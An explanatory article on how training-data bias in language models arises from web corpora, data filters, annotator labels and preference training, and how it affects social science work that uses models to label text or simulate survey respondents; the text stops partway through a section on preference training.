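# Training-data bias in generative AI and its effects on research about people

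## How language models are trained and used in research about people

Training-data bias is a systematic skew that a generative AI model acquires from its training data. Most of that data is text from the web and books, and a smaller part is judgements about which answers are good. Both represent some people poorly and repeat stereotypes about others. The skew has become a problem for research methods because social scientists, designers and health researchers now use these models to label interviews, answer surveys in place of people, and write fictional users and patients for studies. It can then end up in published findings about gender, race, disability, migration, politics or health.

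Large language models are programs that continue a piece of text. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) describes how they do this. The program splits the user's prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), computes how likely each token is to come next, adds a likely one, and repeats the process with the longer text until it meets a stopping rule. Whatever a model writes about nurses or refugees comes from these probabilities, which are set during training.

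### From raw text to assistant

Most developers do not publish their training data. Some let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, but often leave out the exact data mixture, the filtering steps and the rejected sources, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data and intermediate versions of the models for every stage of training, which makes Olmo 3 a convenient example of how models are trained.

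Developers begin by collecting text and discarding much of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they weight the mixture towards sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia and books, delete duplicate pages and documents, and filter the rest with rules of thumb. The Olmo 3 team assembled a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and drew from it a training mix of about 6 trillion, in which text that scores well on quality can appear more than once. Someone has to decide what counts as "quality", and that decision favours some writers over others. *Bias in Large Language Models* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) notes that academic papers are fairly neutral in tone but lack the variety of everyday speech, while unmoderated web pages contain hateful content. Leaving out a group or viewpoint, even by accident, biases the model towards those that remain.

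Next comes pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across this whole corpus. For a text of T tokens, training adjusts the model's weights to make the following quantity small:

−(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. On average, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, whether or not those frequencies match the world. If 80 percent of passages with a certain opening continue with "he", the best prediction gives "he" a probability of 80 percent, whatever share of the people in question are men.

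People also make choices at this stage, mostly about the order and emphasis of the training data. After the main run, the Olmo team trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and deliberately mixed in instructions and worked reasoning. The result is a base model, meaning a model that has finished pretraining but has had no later training. Because Olmo 3's base model had already been trained on assistant-style examples, it complicates the use of base models as a clean record of what the web contains.

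A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant and takes far less time than the earlier training. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, it took about 9 of the 56 days. Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on example answers. The model still predicts the next token, but the text is now a request followed by a good reply.

Often a few people decide which replies are good, and software extends their judgement to millions of cases. The developers of ZGCM-1, a model for mathematics and web search, began with rules and then had another model, calibrated against human annotations, grade the candidates. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that discarding about half the raw examples gave better results overall than keeping them all. The team behind the Swiss model Apertus screened its examples for "ideological sensitivity", among other things.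 Volunteers labelled a representative subset, and the team used their labels to choose and calibrate the classifier that labelled the rest (*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, 2026). The team needed a classifier because nobody can read five million examples by hand. But what counts as ideologically sensitive is a political judgement, and a small group's judgement shaped the whole dataset.

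In preference training, an annotator, which may be a person or another model, sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers then either train the assistant directly on these pairs, as the Olmo team did, or use them to train a reward model, whose scores are used to train the assistant. Developers also choose who the annotators are, what instructions they follow and what happens when they disagree. The training stages can overlap. For LFM2, another family of models, developers added the winning answers from preference pairs to the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage, according to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025).

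Many developers finish with tasks whose answers a program can check, chiefly mathematics and code. Questions about people seldom have answers of that kind.

### Two senses of bias

The word "bias" has two meanings in this field, which causes much confusion. A model can have either kind of bias without the other. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model portrays or treats social groups. Statistical bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value, whatever its social meaning.

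Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of online posts are toxic, and has 1,000 posts in African American English and 1,000 in standard American English. Trained readers found 200 toxic posts in each set. A model labels 250 posts toxic in the first set and 150 in the second. Its overall estimate is 400 out of 2,000, or 20 percent, which is correct, so the estimate has no statistical bias. But the model overstates toxicity in African American English and understates it in standard American English, which is a social bias. A model that labeled 250 posts toxic in each set would have a statistical bias but not this social bias, because it would treat the dialects alike but put the overall figure five percentage points too high.

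Suppose the researcher instead asks whether the two dialects differ in toxicity. The true difference is zero, but the first model's labels show a difference of ten points. The labels are the same as before, but the model's social bias now produces statistical bias because the new question compares the groups. These figures are invented, but Guo and colleagues cite 2019 work showing a similar pattern, in which hate-speech detectors flagged African American English as offensive more readily than standard English.

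### What researchers do with the models

The simplest use of a language model in this research is to label text. A researcher writes an instruction, attaches an interview answer or a headline, and records the label the model returns. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) collected 50 measurement tasks, a few of them simulations, from flagship social science journals. In 29 of the 50, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. In one paper, for example, researchers asked a model to mark posts 1 if offensive and 0 if not. Without a definition, the model's training determines what it counts as offensive.

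Other researchers use the model as the respondent. In a 2023 study, Argyle and colleagues took the demographic details of real participants in the American National Election Study, turned them into backstories, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer as each person would. A model prompted this way is called a simulated respondent, and researchers often call a set of them a silicon sample. The practice has since spread to behavioural experiments, economics and product design (*When Synthetic Users Fail*, 2026).

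Researchers also use models to write material for studies, such as personas (fictional users for whom designers build a product), patient cases for testing clinical judgement, and texts for participants in an experiment to read. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey of practice in political science, lists writing experimental treatments among its six main applications. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, note that researchers use synthetic data for both prototyping and direct analysis. Bias can enter through details the prompt leaves open. For example, if a researcher asks for a patient with diabetes without specifying sex, ethnicity or income, the model may add all three.

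Most researchers who answer surveys about AI now use it in their work. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 81 percent of 1,260 quantitative social scientists had used generative AI in their research. Anthropic sells a generative AI model and recruited people by offering access to it, so keen users are probably over-represented. But APPAM's *2026 AI Survey* (2026), from an American association for public policy research, found a similar share. Of its 322 respondents, 84 percent had used a general AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, and a third used AI tools daily or almost daily. In surveys by the publisher Wiley, which Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”* summarises, the share using AI for research and publication tasks rose from 45 percent in 2024 to 62 percent in 2025.

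Most of this use has little to do with measuring people. Anthropic's respondents mainly used AI to write code and edit prose. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports on a Springer Nature survey of 10,480 researchers in March 2026, in which nearly half said they often used AI to find information and edit. Few surveys cover work with data separately. One that did, in *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), found that 69 percent of 816 authors had never used a language model to clean or analyse data and 73 percent had never used one to generate data. It ran from November 2023 to April 2024, and the figures have very likely changed since. In the first half of 2025, Alvero and colleagues found that 22 percent of computational sociologists and 14 percent of other authors in sociology journals used generative AI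 for analysis, a category that includes writing and debugging code. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) also hints that few researchers use models to label text on a large scale. It reports that only 8 percent of the APPAM respondents had used a model through a programming interface, the usual route for labelling thousands of texts.

Desai and colleagues examined 2,143 papers published in eight flagship journals between 2022 and late 2025 and found that 27 (a little over 1 percent) used a language model to measure a social concept. Of these, 25 labelled data and 2 simulated survey participants. Journals publish slowly, and Desai and colleagues expect a much larger surge. Researchers who write about methods are more enthusiastic. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 computational social science papers relevant to automated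 labelling and found only 8 that argue against it. A 2025 review cited in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) found that 34 percent of papers on language models and surveys were about simulation. Researchers are writing a great deal about these uses, but findings that depend on them are only beginning to appear.

### Where the bias matters most

A language model's mistakes are more likely to harm people in research on a socially sensitive subject than in a task like sorting press releases by date. The reasons for this tend to occur together.

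People from different groups can interpret the same words differently. Whether a remark about disability is demeaning depends partly on who hears it, and a migrant and a native-born voter may mean different things by "integration". A model used to label text has to assign one interpretation, while a model used to simulate a respondent has to reflect how that person's group would interpret the words.

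The people under study are also often scarce in the training text, or present mainly in what others have written about them. Guo and colleagues give the example of models that learn mostly from Western sources and acquire a skewed picture of other cultures. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a result from Singapore in which simulated respondents were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Scarcity of training text may help to explain this result. Some models also refuse to label sensitive content, and Desai and colleagues warn that if the refused texts differ systematically from the rest, dropping them biases the later analysis.

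These errors can also have effects outside research. In *Social Scientists on the Role of AI in Research* (Chakravorti, Wang and colleagues, 2025), some participants worried about this because research like theirs informs policy and public opinion. They named policing, surveillance and health care as areas where uncritical use of AI could perpetuate discrimination.

### What researchers disagree about

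Five views recur in the literature. They are not all rivals, and a person could hold several at once.

1. Skewed text is the main cause of the bias, because a model learns which words occur together and so repeats the imbalances in what people have written.
2. Subjective labels are a separate cause, because training on judgements such as "toxic" or "helpful" builds in the outlook of whoever made them.
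3. Models can stand in for human groups, since a model with enough detail about a person will answer much as similar people do.
4. Models misrepresent the people they imitate, describing groups as outsiders imagine them and showing less variety within a group than its real members do.
5. Bias is a measurement error, and researchers can correct it by having trained people label a sample of the data.

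Researchers disagree about whether bias enters in pretraining or in later training, and about whether models exaggerate the skew in their data or merely reproduce it. They also disagree about how closely simulated respondents match real people, especially for small groups, and whether errors in AI labelling change a study's conclusions.

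## The view that skewed text is the main cause

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its corpus, including any prejudices in it. If the corpus contains little writing by some groups and many clichés about others, a model that predicts it well will reproduce both faults. Pretraining also uses far more text than any later stage. On this view, the bias comes from the text, though later training may soften or hide it.

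Researchers have thoroughly documented the skew in training text. They have done less to show that it causes the skew in what models write, and most of the doubt about this view is about that causal link.

### Who is missing from web text

Most pretraining text comes from the web, so it matters a great deal who writes web pages. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), an audit of six corpora for a tilt towards American English, lists Wikipedia at 4.3 billion tokens and RefinedWeb, a corpus of filtered web pages, at 600 billion.

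In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) made one of the first close inspections of such a corpus, C4, which holds about 365 million pages from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. C4 excludes most of the world's languages because its makers kept a page only if software rated it at least 99 percent likely to be in English. But many English speakers are missing too. About half of the pages in a sample were hosted in the United States. For every 1,000 American pages there were 34 from India, one from the Philippines, and less than one each from Pakistan and Nigeria, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to where a page comes from, since a Nigerian business may rent space on an American server, but this would have to be extremely common to account for a gap of this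 size.

Some dialects are also scarce in training text. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 mostly English corpora for African American English. The dialect made up 0.07 percent of the documents in C4 and at most 0.18 percent in any corpus. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the share was 0.0009 percent.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) matched names in Common Crawl pages to an encyclopedic database. Their counts imply that about 21 percent of the mentions were of women. The database lists more men than women, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

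*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, argues that making a dataset larger does not make it more diverse. People with poor internet access write little online, and people who face harassment on a platform tend to leave it. Developers' choice of sources narrows the range further. The text behind GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and most American Reddit users were men under about 30. So a crawl ten times as large reaches more of the same kinds of writers. The later counts by Deas and colleagues fit this argument: FineWeb has more than 100 times as many documents as C4, but the estimated share in African American English is lower, at 0.03 percent.

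Making a dataset larger may even make its content worse. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), Birhane and colleagues compared two versions of LAION, a collection of captioned web images, one with 400 million image-caption pairs and the other with 2 billion. The rate of hateful captions was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger version. Developers use LAION to train image models, so the finding applies to language models only by analogy.

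### What the filters remove

The filters that developers apply to these crawls remove some groups' writing more often than others'. The crudest filter is a list of banned words. The makers of C4 dropped every page that contained a word from a list first compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. Dodge and colleagues estimated that this removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 percent in White-aligned English. The list did catch a lot of what it was meant to catch, though just 31 percent of the removed pages belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. In a small sample of removed pages, 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" and 22 percent of those that mentioned "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

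The dialect figures are less reliable than they look. Both teams identified African American English with the same classifier, which was trained on tweets. Deas and colleagues showed some of the texts it had flagged to three native speakers, who saw features of the dialect in fewer than half of them, and in only 23 percent of those with the highest classifier confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. African American English may therefore be even rarer than the counts suggest, and some of the 42 percent that the word list removed was probably junk.

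Quality filters favour web pages that resemble reference text, such as Wikipedia or books. A developer trains a classifier to tell the reference text from random web pages, then uses its scores to choose pages. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners described themselves on an "about" page. With a filter that imitated GPT-3's, discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages removed 33 percent of those by home inspectors and 24 percent of those by realtors. Keeping only the top tenth retained 38 percent of pages by news correspondents. Across occupations, lower prestige was weakly associated with lower scores. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested GPT-3's filter on high school newspapers and, according to Lucy and colleagues, found that it gave higher scores to writing from wealthier,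 more educated and urban areas.

Some results of the same experiment don't fit this view. Websites by individuals scored better than those by organisations, and a country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores. Subject matter generally explained more than the writer's identity or location. Quality filters seem to select largely by topic, and some groups lose out because they write about kitchens and quilts rather than software and news. Region still mattered for the filters that detect English. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from East Asia as an English page from Northern Europe, partly because the East Asian pages often include a second language.

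Filters also differ in whose mentions they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured the share of mentions of named people that each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" to mean people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
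| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Word lists and toxicity classifiers remove proportionally more mentions of women, the result Stranisci and Hardmeier stress. But the quality filters remove much more text, and more of it is about men. By the table's figures, the Reddit-based filter alone would raise women's share of mentions from about 21 to about 25 percent. The remaining text may not treat women any better, because this filter kept 69 percent of the sentences that other filters had marked as harmful.

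A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined sentences mentioning transgender or cisgender people that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list of sexual words had flagged 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages cover only flagged sentences, so they don't show how much of all web text about transgender people the filters would remove. A list of slurs had flagged a slightly lower share of the transgender mentions than of the cisgender ones, so the effect depends heavily on which list a developer chooses.

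### Absence and caricature

A corpus can leave out a group or present it mainly as a stereotype, and the two problems need different remedies. When a group is missing, a model will tend to fall back on what it learned about other people, whereas stereotyped text gives the model plenty of information about the group that is wrong.

Both problems affect African American English. Deas and colleagues found that about 12 percent of the documents their classifier picked out in C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but few people talk that way to a doctor or an interviewer. Among texts that did have features of the dialect, the native speakers judged that 51 percent were probably not by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and some came from company social media accounts that imitated the style to sell things. The annotators also rated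 about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they barely agreed on which ones, so that figure deserves little weight.

More text would help with absence. It could make the caricature worse if the extra text were more lyrics and more advertising.

### How prediction learns associations

Pretraining never gives a model a rule such as "nurses are women". The model picks up the association from how often words occur together. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is a standard measure of this. It compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

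PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of sentences that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A PMI of zero means that the words appear together as often as expected by chance. Each additional point doubles the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrence.

In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 sentences, "nurse" occurs in 1,000, "she" in 100,000, and both together in 400. If the words were unrelated, they would share 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 100 sentences. They share four times as many, so the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. "He" is more common, with 150,000 sentences, so chance predicts 150 with "nurse". The corpus has only 75, half the expected number, so the PMI is log₂ 0.5 = −1.

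A model has to use this difference to predict the corpus well. Across all sentences, "he" is one and a half times as common as "she", but in sentences about nurses, "she" is more than five times as common as "he". Knowing that the subject is a nurse therefore multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by eight, or 2³, because the two PMIs differ by three. PMI is a simplification, since real models use the whole preceding passage and not just pairs of words, but training pushes them to use the difference in the same way.

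These associations are less reliable for rare words. Suppose the name of a small ethnic group occurs in five of the million sentences. By chance, an average of 0.5 of those sentences would also contain "she". If one does, the PMI is 1, and if two do, it is 2. That one extra sentence raises the score as much as hundreds would for "nurse". A group that is rarely mentioned can therefore acquire a strong association from a handful of pages, which is one way that underrepresented groups come to be caricatured.

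PMI also doesn't show why two words occur together. Most nurses are women, so a corpus that reported this accurately would still produce a positive score for "nurse" and "woman".

### From the text to the model

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) provides the classic evidence that such associations reach a trained system. The researchers studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar contexts close together. For each word, they took its average similarity to pleasant words and subtracted its average similarity to unpleasant ones. In embeddings from web text, names common among white Americans scored as more pleasant than names common among Black Americans. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words. Psychologists have found the same associations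 in people through timed sorting tests. An occupation's closeness to female words also tracked the actual share of women in it, with a correlation of about 0.9. The embeddings encoded prejudice and labour statistics in the same way, with nothing to distinguish one from the other.

Dodge and colleagues looked for a link between the text in one corpus, C4, and the behaviour of UnifiedQA, a language model built on another model pretrained on C4. They asked it 294,000 questions that required a choice between two ethnicities, for example over which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to choose "Jewish" for favourable descriptions and "Arab" for unfavourable ones. In C4, 73 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 66 percent near "Arab". The gap was smaller in the corpus's *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. These results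 suggest a link, but Dodge and colleagues say they did not show a causal one, and they checked only the pair of groups on which the model was already most polarised.

An experiment by Feng, Park and colleagues comes closer to showing cause. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), they continued the pretraining of two small models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media. They then trained all the versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples. Models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against groups such as Black and LGBTQ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against white people or men. Models also tended to be stricter about misinformation from sources on the other political side. Because the labels were identical, the differences must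 have come from the text.

This result is worrying for researchers who use models to label posts, because a model's accuracy can depend on which group a post attacks, and an overall accuracy score would not reveal this. The experiment shows that text can cause this kind of bias, but it used small models and concentrated doses of partisan text. Determining whether text is the main cause of bias in today's assistants would require experiments that vary the pretraining mix and the later training separately.

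### What the models write

If skewed text is the main cause, models should leave out the people their training text leaves out and caricature the people it caricatures. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, found both patterns in 500,000 short stories written by five models from 2023, including ChatGPT and Claude. The prompts asked for stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships, and never mentioned race or gender. The researchers estimated characters' race from their first names, then divided each group's share of characters by its share of the US population, so a ratio of 1 would be proportional. The ratio was about 1.3 for White characters, the typical ratio for every other racial group was below 0.7, and the ratio for characters with non-binary pronouns was 0.1.

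When a prompt called for one person to help another, minority characters appeared, but mostly as the person who needed help. In the school stories, Maria was a struggling student 13,580 times and a star student 364 times, while John was a struggling student 3,005 times and a star student 5,239 times. A Native American character held the more powerful role in 19 stories, and in 18 of them the character taught an old-fashioned hobby such as making dreamcatchers.

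The same skew could enter personas and patient cases, but the stories are weaker evidence about its cause. The companies had not published their training data, so nobody could trace Maria to it. Shieh and colleagues call the systems "base models", but ChatGPT and Claude had been through post-training, which could also have shaped the stories.

The same problem affects *Which Humans?* (2023), in which Atari, Xue and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to a GPT model and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of −0.70). A corpus full of American pages would produce this pattern, but American annotators might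 also produce it.

In *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) tested language models for stereotypes that Western benchmarks miss. They asked 107 volunteers in Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal which stereotypes they knew and collected 1,163. They then paired each with its opposite, such as "Women are caring" and "Women are uncaring", and recorded which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. An unbiased model should favour the stereotype in about half the pairs. Nine of eleven models favoured it significantly more often, in 63 to 78 percent of pairs. The two exceptions were specialised for finance and biomedicine, where such stereotypes are presumably rare, which is consistent with skewed text being the cause. But "uncaring" is a much rarer word than "caring", so some of the measured preference is probably for common words rather than for stereotypes.

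### Better data, and its limits

The least controversial remedy is documentation. Dodge and colleagues recommend that whoever builds a corpus report where the pages came from, what they contain and what the filters removed. Bender and colleagues go further and advise developers not to collect more text than they can afford to document. Developers have instead moved away from documentation. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones mostly describe filtering in general terms or not at all. Documentation would let a social scientist check whether a group is in the data before using a model to represent it, though it would not remove any bias.

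Curation changes the data itself. Dodge and colleagues advise against banned-word lists altogether. Stranisci and colleagues would keep the lists but have developers publish how often each one flags different groups, and would consult members of those groups. Developers can also choose sources deliberately. The makers of Bloom, a 2022 multilingual model, held hackathons where research communities listed websites worth collecting. Deas and colleagues suspect that, for African American English, the choice of sources matters more than filtering. Most of the filters they tested scored transcripts of natural conversation above tweets and lyrics, but few such transcripts exist online.

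Broader collection can harm the people it is supposed to help by exposing private writing, and some communities may not want companies to train on their words at all. Adjusting for many kinds of bias at once is also difficult, since a source that is fair to one group may be unfair to another. Adding languages may not reduce stereotyping much either. Qwen 2.5, which supports more than 140 languages, several of them African, favoured stereotypes in 71 percent of the AfriStereo pairs, as did GPT-Neo, an older model trained mostly on English.

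A deeper objection is that even perfectly representative text would carry society's prejudices. AfriStereo's African volunteers reported stereotypes they hear from people around them, including that Igbo people are obsessed with money and that northern Nigerians are uneducated. Training on more Nigerian text would include more Nigerian voices, but it would also bring in these beliefs.

A further problem for small groups is that outsiders can write most of the text about them, even in a corpus that represents everyone in proportion. Suppose a minority makes up 1 percent of a population, everyone writes the same amount, and members mention their own group ten times as often as other people do. Outsiders would still account for about 91 percent of mentions of the group, so a model trained on that corpus would learn mostly what outsiders think about the group.

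Defenders of curation can reply that developers should give extra weight to what people write about themselves, rather than try to mirror society. That is reasonable, but somebody then has to decide which text to keep. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences from the web. The students marked 41 for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, and another 22 as worth keeping because removing them would make sex workers invisible. Both groups included advertisements for much the same services.

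## The view that subjective labels are a separate cause

Two other students might have sorted those advertisements differently. On the second view, this dependence on who judges is a separate source of bias, and even a model pretrained on a perfectly balanced corpus would acquire it from later training on people's judgements.

There is good evidence that subjective labels are a separate cause of bias in simple classifiers, which learn directly from labels. This is harder to show for the reward models used to train today's assistants, because a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model and already has biases from its corpus.

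### Labels with no single correct value

"Toxic" and "offensive" are harder to label consistently than whether a post contains a swear word, because they describe a text's effect on people, and people react differently. The label also depends on whose reaction annotators are asked about. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers about tweets in African American English. The workers said that a tweet offended them 26.9 percent of the time, but that it could offend someone 42.5 percent of the time. "Better answer" is even vaguer. One annotator may prefer the shorter reply and another the more cautious one, but the data will show only which reply each of them chose.

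Annotators often disagree. In HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 online posts, three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the three were not unanimous on 48.7 percent of the training posts. In the test set, 43 percent of the disagreements were only about whether a post was hate speech or offensive. The workers also highlighted the words behind each decision, and in 58 percent of the pairs who split between those two labels, more than half of the highlighted words were the same. Most of these pairs seem to have noticed the same words but applied different standards for hate speech. With three labels per post, though, nobody can be sure whether a lone dissenter had a different standard or was careless.

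Collecting more labels doesn't always resolve disagreement among annotators. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, cites earlier work in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Even on that fairly dry question, they kept disagreeing as researchers gathered more ratings.

### What a majority vote removes

Developers usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. This works well for careless mistakes, because annotators tend to make them on different posts, where the other annotators can outvote them, but not when a minority consistently sees something that the majority doesn't.

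Suppose that 20 percent of annotators always find a certain kind of joke about disability demeaning, and the other 80 percent never do. With three randomly chosen annotators per joke, the minority wins the vote about 10 percent of the time. With five annotators it wins about 6 percent of the time, and with eleven about 1 percent. Hiring more annotators, the usual way to correct careless labels, therefore makes the minority's judgement even less likely to become the label. A classifier trained on these votes that always picks the more likely label would label none of the jokes demeaning.

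Accuracy scores tend to hide the loss, because developers compute them against the same majority labels. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity task on which classifiers scored 0.95 against the majority labels and 0.73 when the other annotators' labels counted too. On this measure, a perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Which annotators are outvoted depends on who is in the pool. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred the rules that different groups of annotators seemed to apply when they judged content unsafe. The rules of larger groups, including women, white people and graduates, were closer to the majority vote than those of smaller groups.

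Outsiders often overestimate the harm in posts about a group, though they sometimes underestimate it. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 Americans rated 6,822 posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two trios disagreed on 27.5 percent of posts. Outsiders tended to see more harm than members in posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ people, and less in posts about Asians. A developer therefore couldn't correct the labels by making the classifier stricter or more lenient across the board. The consistent differences in direction are better evidence than the 27.5 percent total, some of which must be chance, since two trios from the same group would also disagree fairly often. The evidence is also limited because language models wrote the posts.

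*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination. That seems right when a group's members share a view that others don't. When they disagree among themselves, a majority vote discards some of their views no matter who takes part.

### The case of African American English

The best-known example is a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled for abuse. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to label it "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

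The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier flagged 46.3 percent of the tweets in African American English that workers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of such tweets in white-aligned English. On a fresh set of tweets, both classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more than twice as often as those in white-aligned English. The dialect was identified by software, which makes mistakes, but the skew also appeared among authors who had reported their own race, with tweets by African Americans 1.5 times as likely as those by white authors to be labelled offensive.

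These correlations don't show that the annotators were wrong, since the tweets may have differed in content as well as dialect. An experiment dealt with this by having three groups of new workers rate the same sample of 1,351 tweets. The researchers told one group each tweet's likely dialect, asked another to consider the author's likely race, and gave the third no such information. The third group said that 42.5 percent of the African American English tweets could offend someone, compared with 33.1 percent for the group told the dialect and 30.1 percent for the group asked to consider race. A line or two of instructions changed a large share of the labels, though some workers may just have been trying not to look prejudiced.

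In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues looked at which annotators give which labels. In one part of the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. All the annotators answered questions about their beliefs.

In the first part, annotators who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. For posts in African American English, the same scale had a correlation of only 0.09 with ratings of racism, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation, and no significant link with ratings of offensiveness. In the second part, however, conservative annotators rated the dialect as more offensive and more racist. Annotators' race made no significant difference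 to their ratings of the dialect in either part.

So annotators' prejudice explains fairly well why a classifier might miss anti-Black posts, but it explains much less of why harmless posts in the dialect get flagged. Recruiting more Black annotators might not solve that second problem.

Sap and colleagues also checked Perspective API, a popular commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the researchers call this part of the study a pilot.

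Developers also filter pretraining data with toxicity classifiers, so labels can change the text that a base model learns from. The two causes of bias are therefore not completely separate.

### From preferences to a tuned model

Preference training can erase a minority's judgement even without a majority vote. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) sets out the two formulas involved.

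The first is for fitting the reward model. The usual choice, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the scores of two answers into the probability that an annotator prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for answers A and B. Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer A. The formula gives 0.7 when r_A − r_B is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

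The second formula is for tuning the assistant. The developer trains it to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. If training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer y is

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(r_y / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. If λ is 0.1 and the model began indifferent between A and B, the odds of A over B become exp(0.85/0.1). Without rounding the gap, that is (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. Three annotators in ten preferred B, and the assistant will almost never write it.

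The result depends heavily on λ. If λ were 1, the assistant would choose A 70 percent of the time, as the annotators did, and if it were 0.5, about 84 percent. The result also depends on the starting model. With λ at 0.1, a model that originally favoured B by 100 to 1 would end up favouring A by about 48 to 1.

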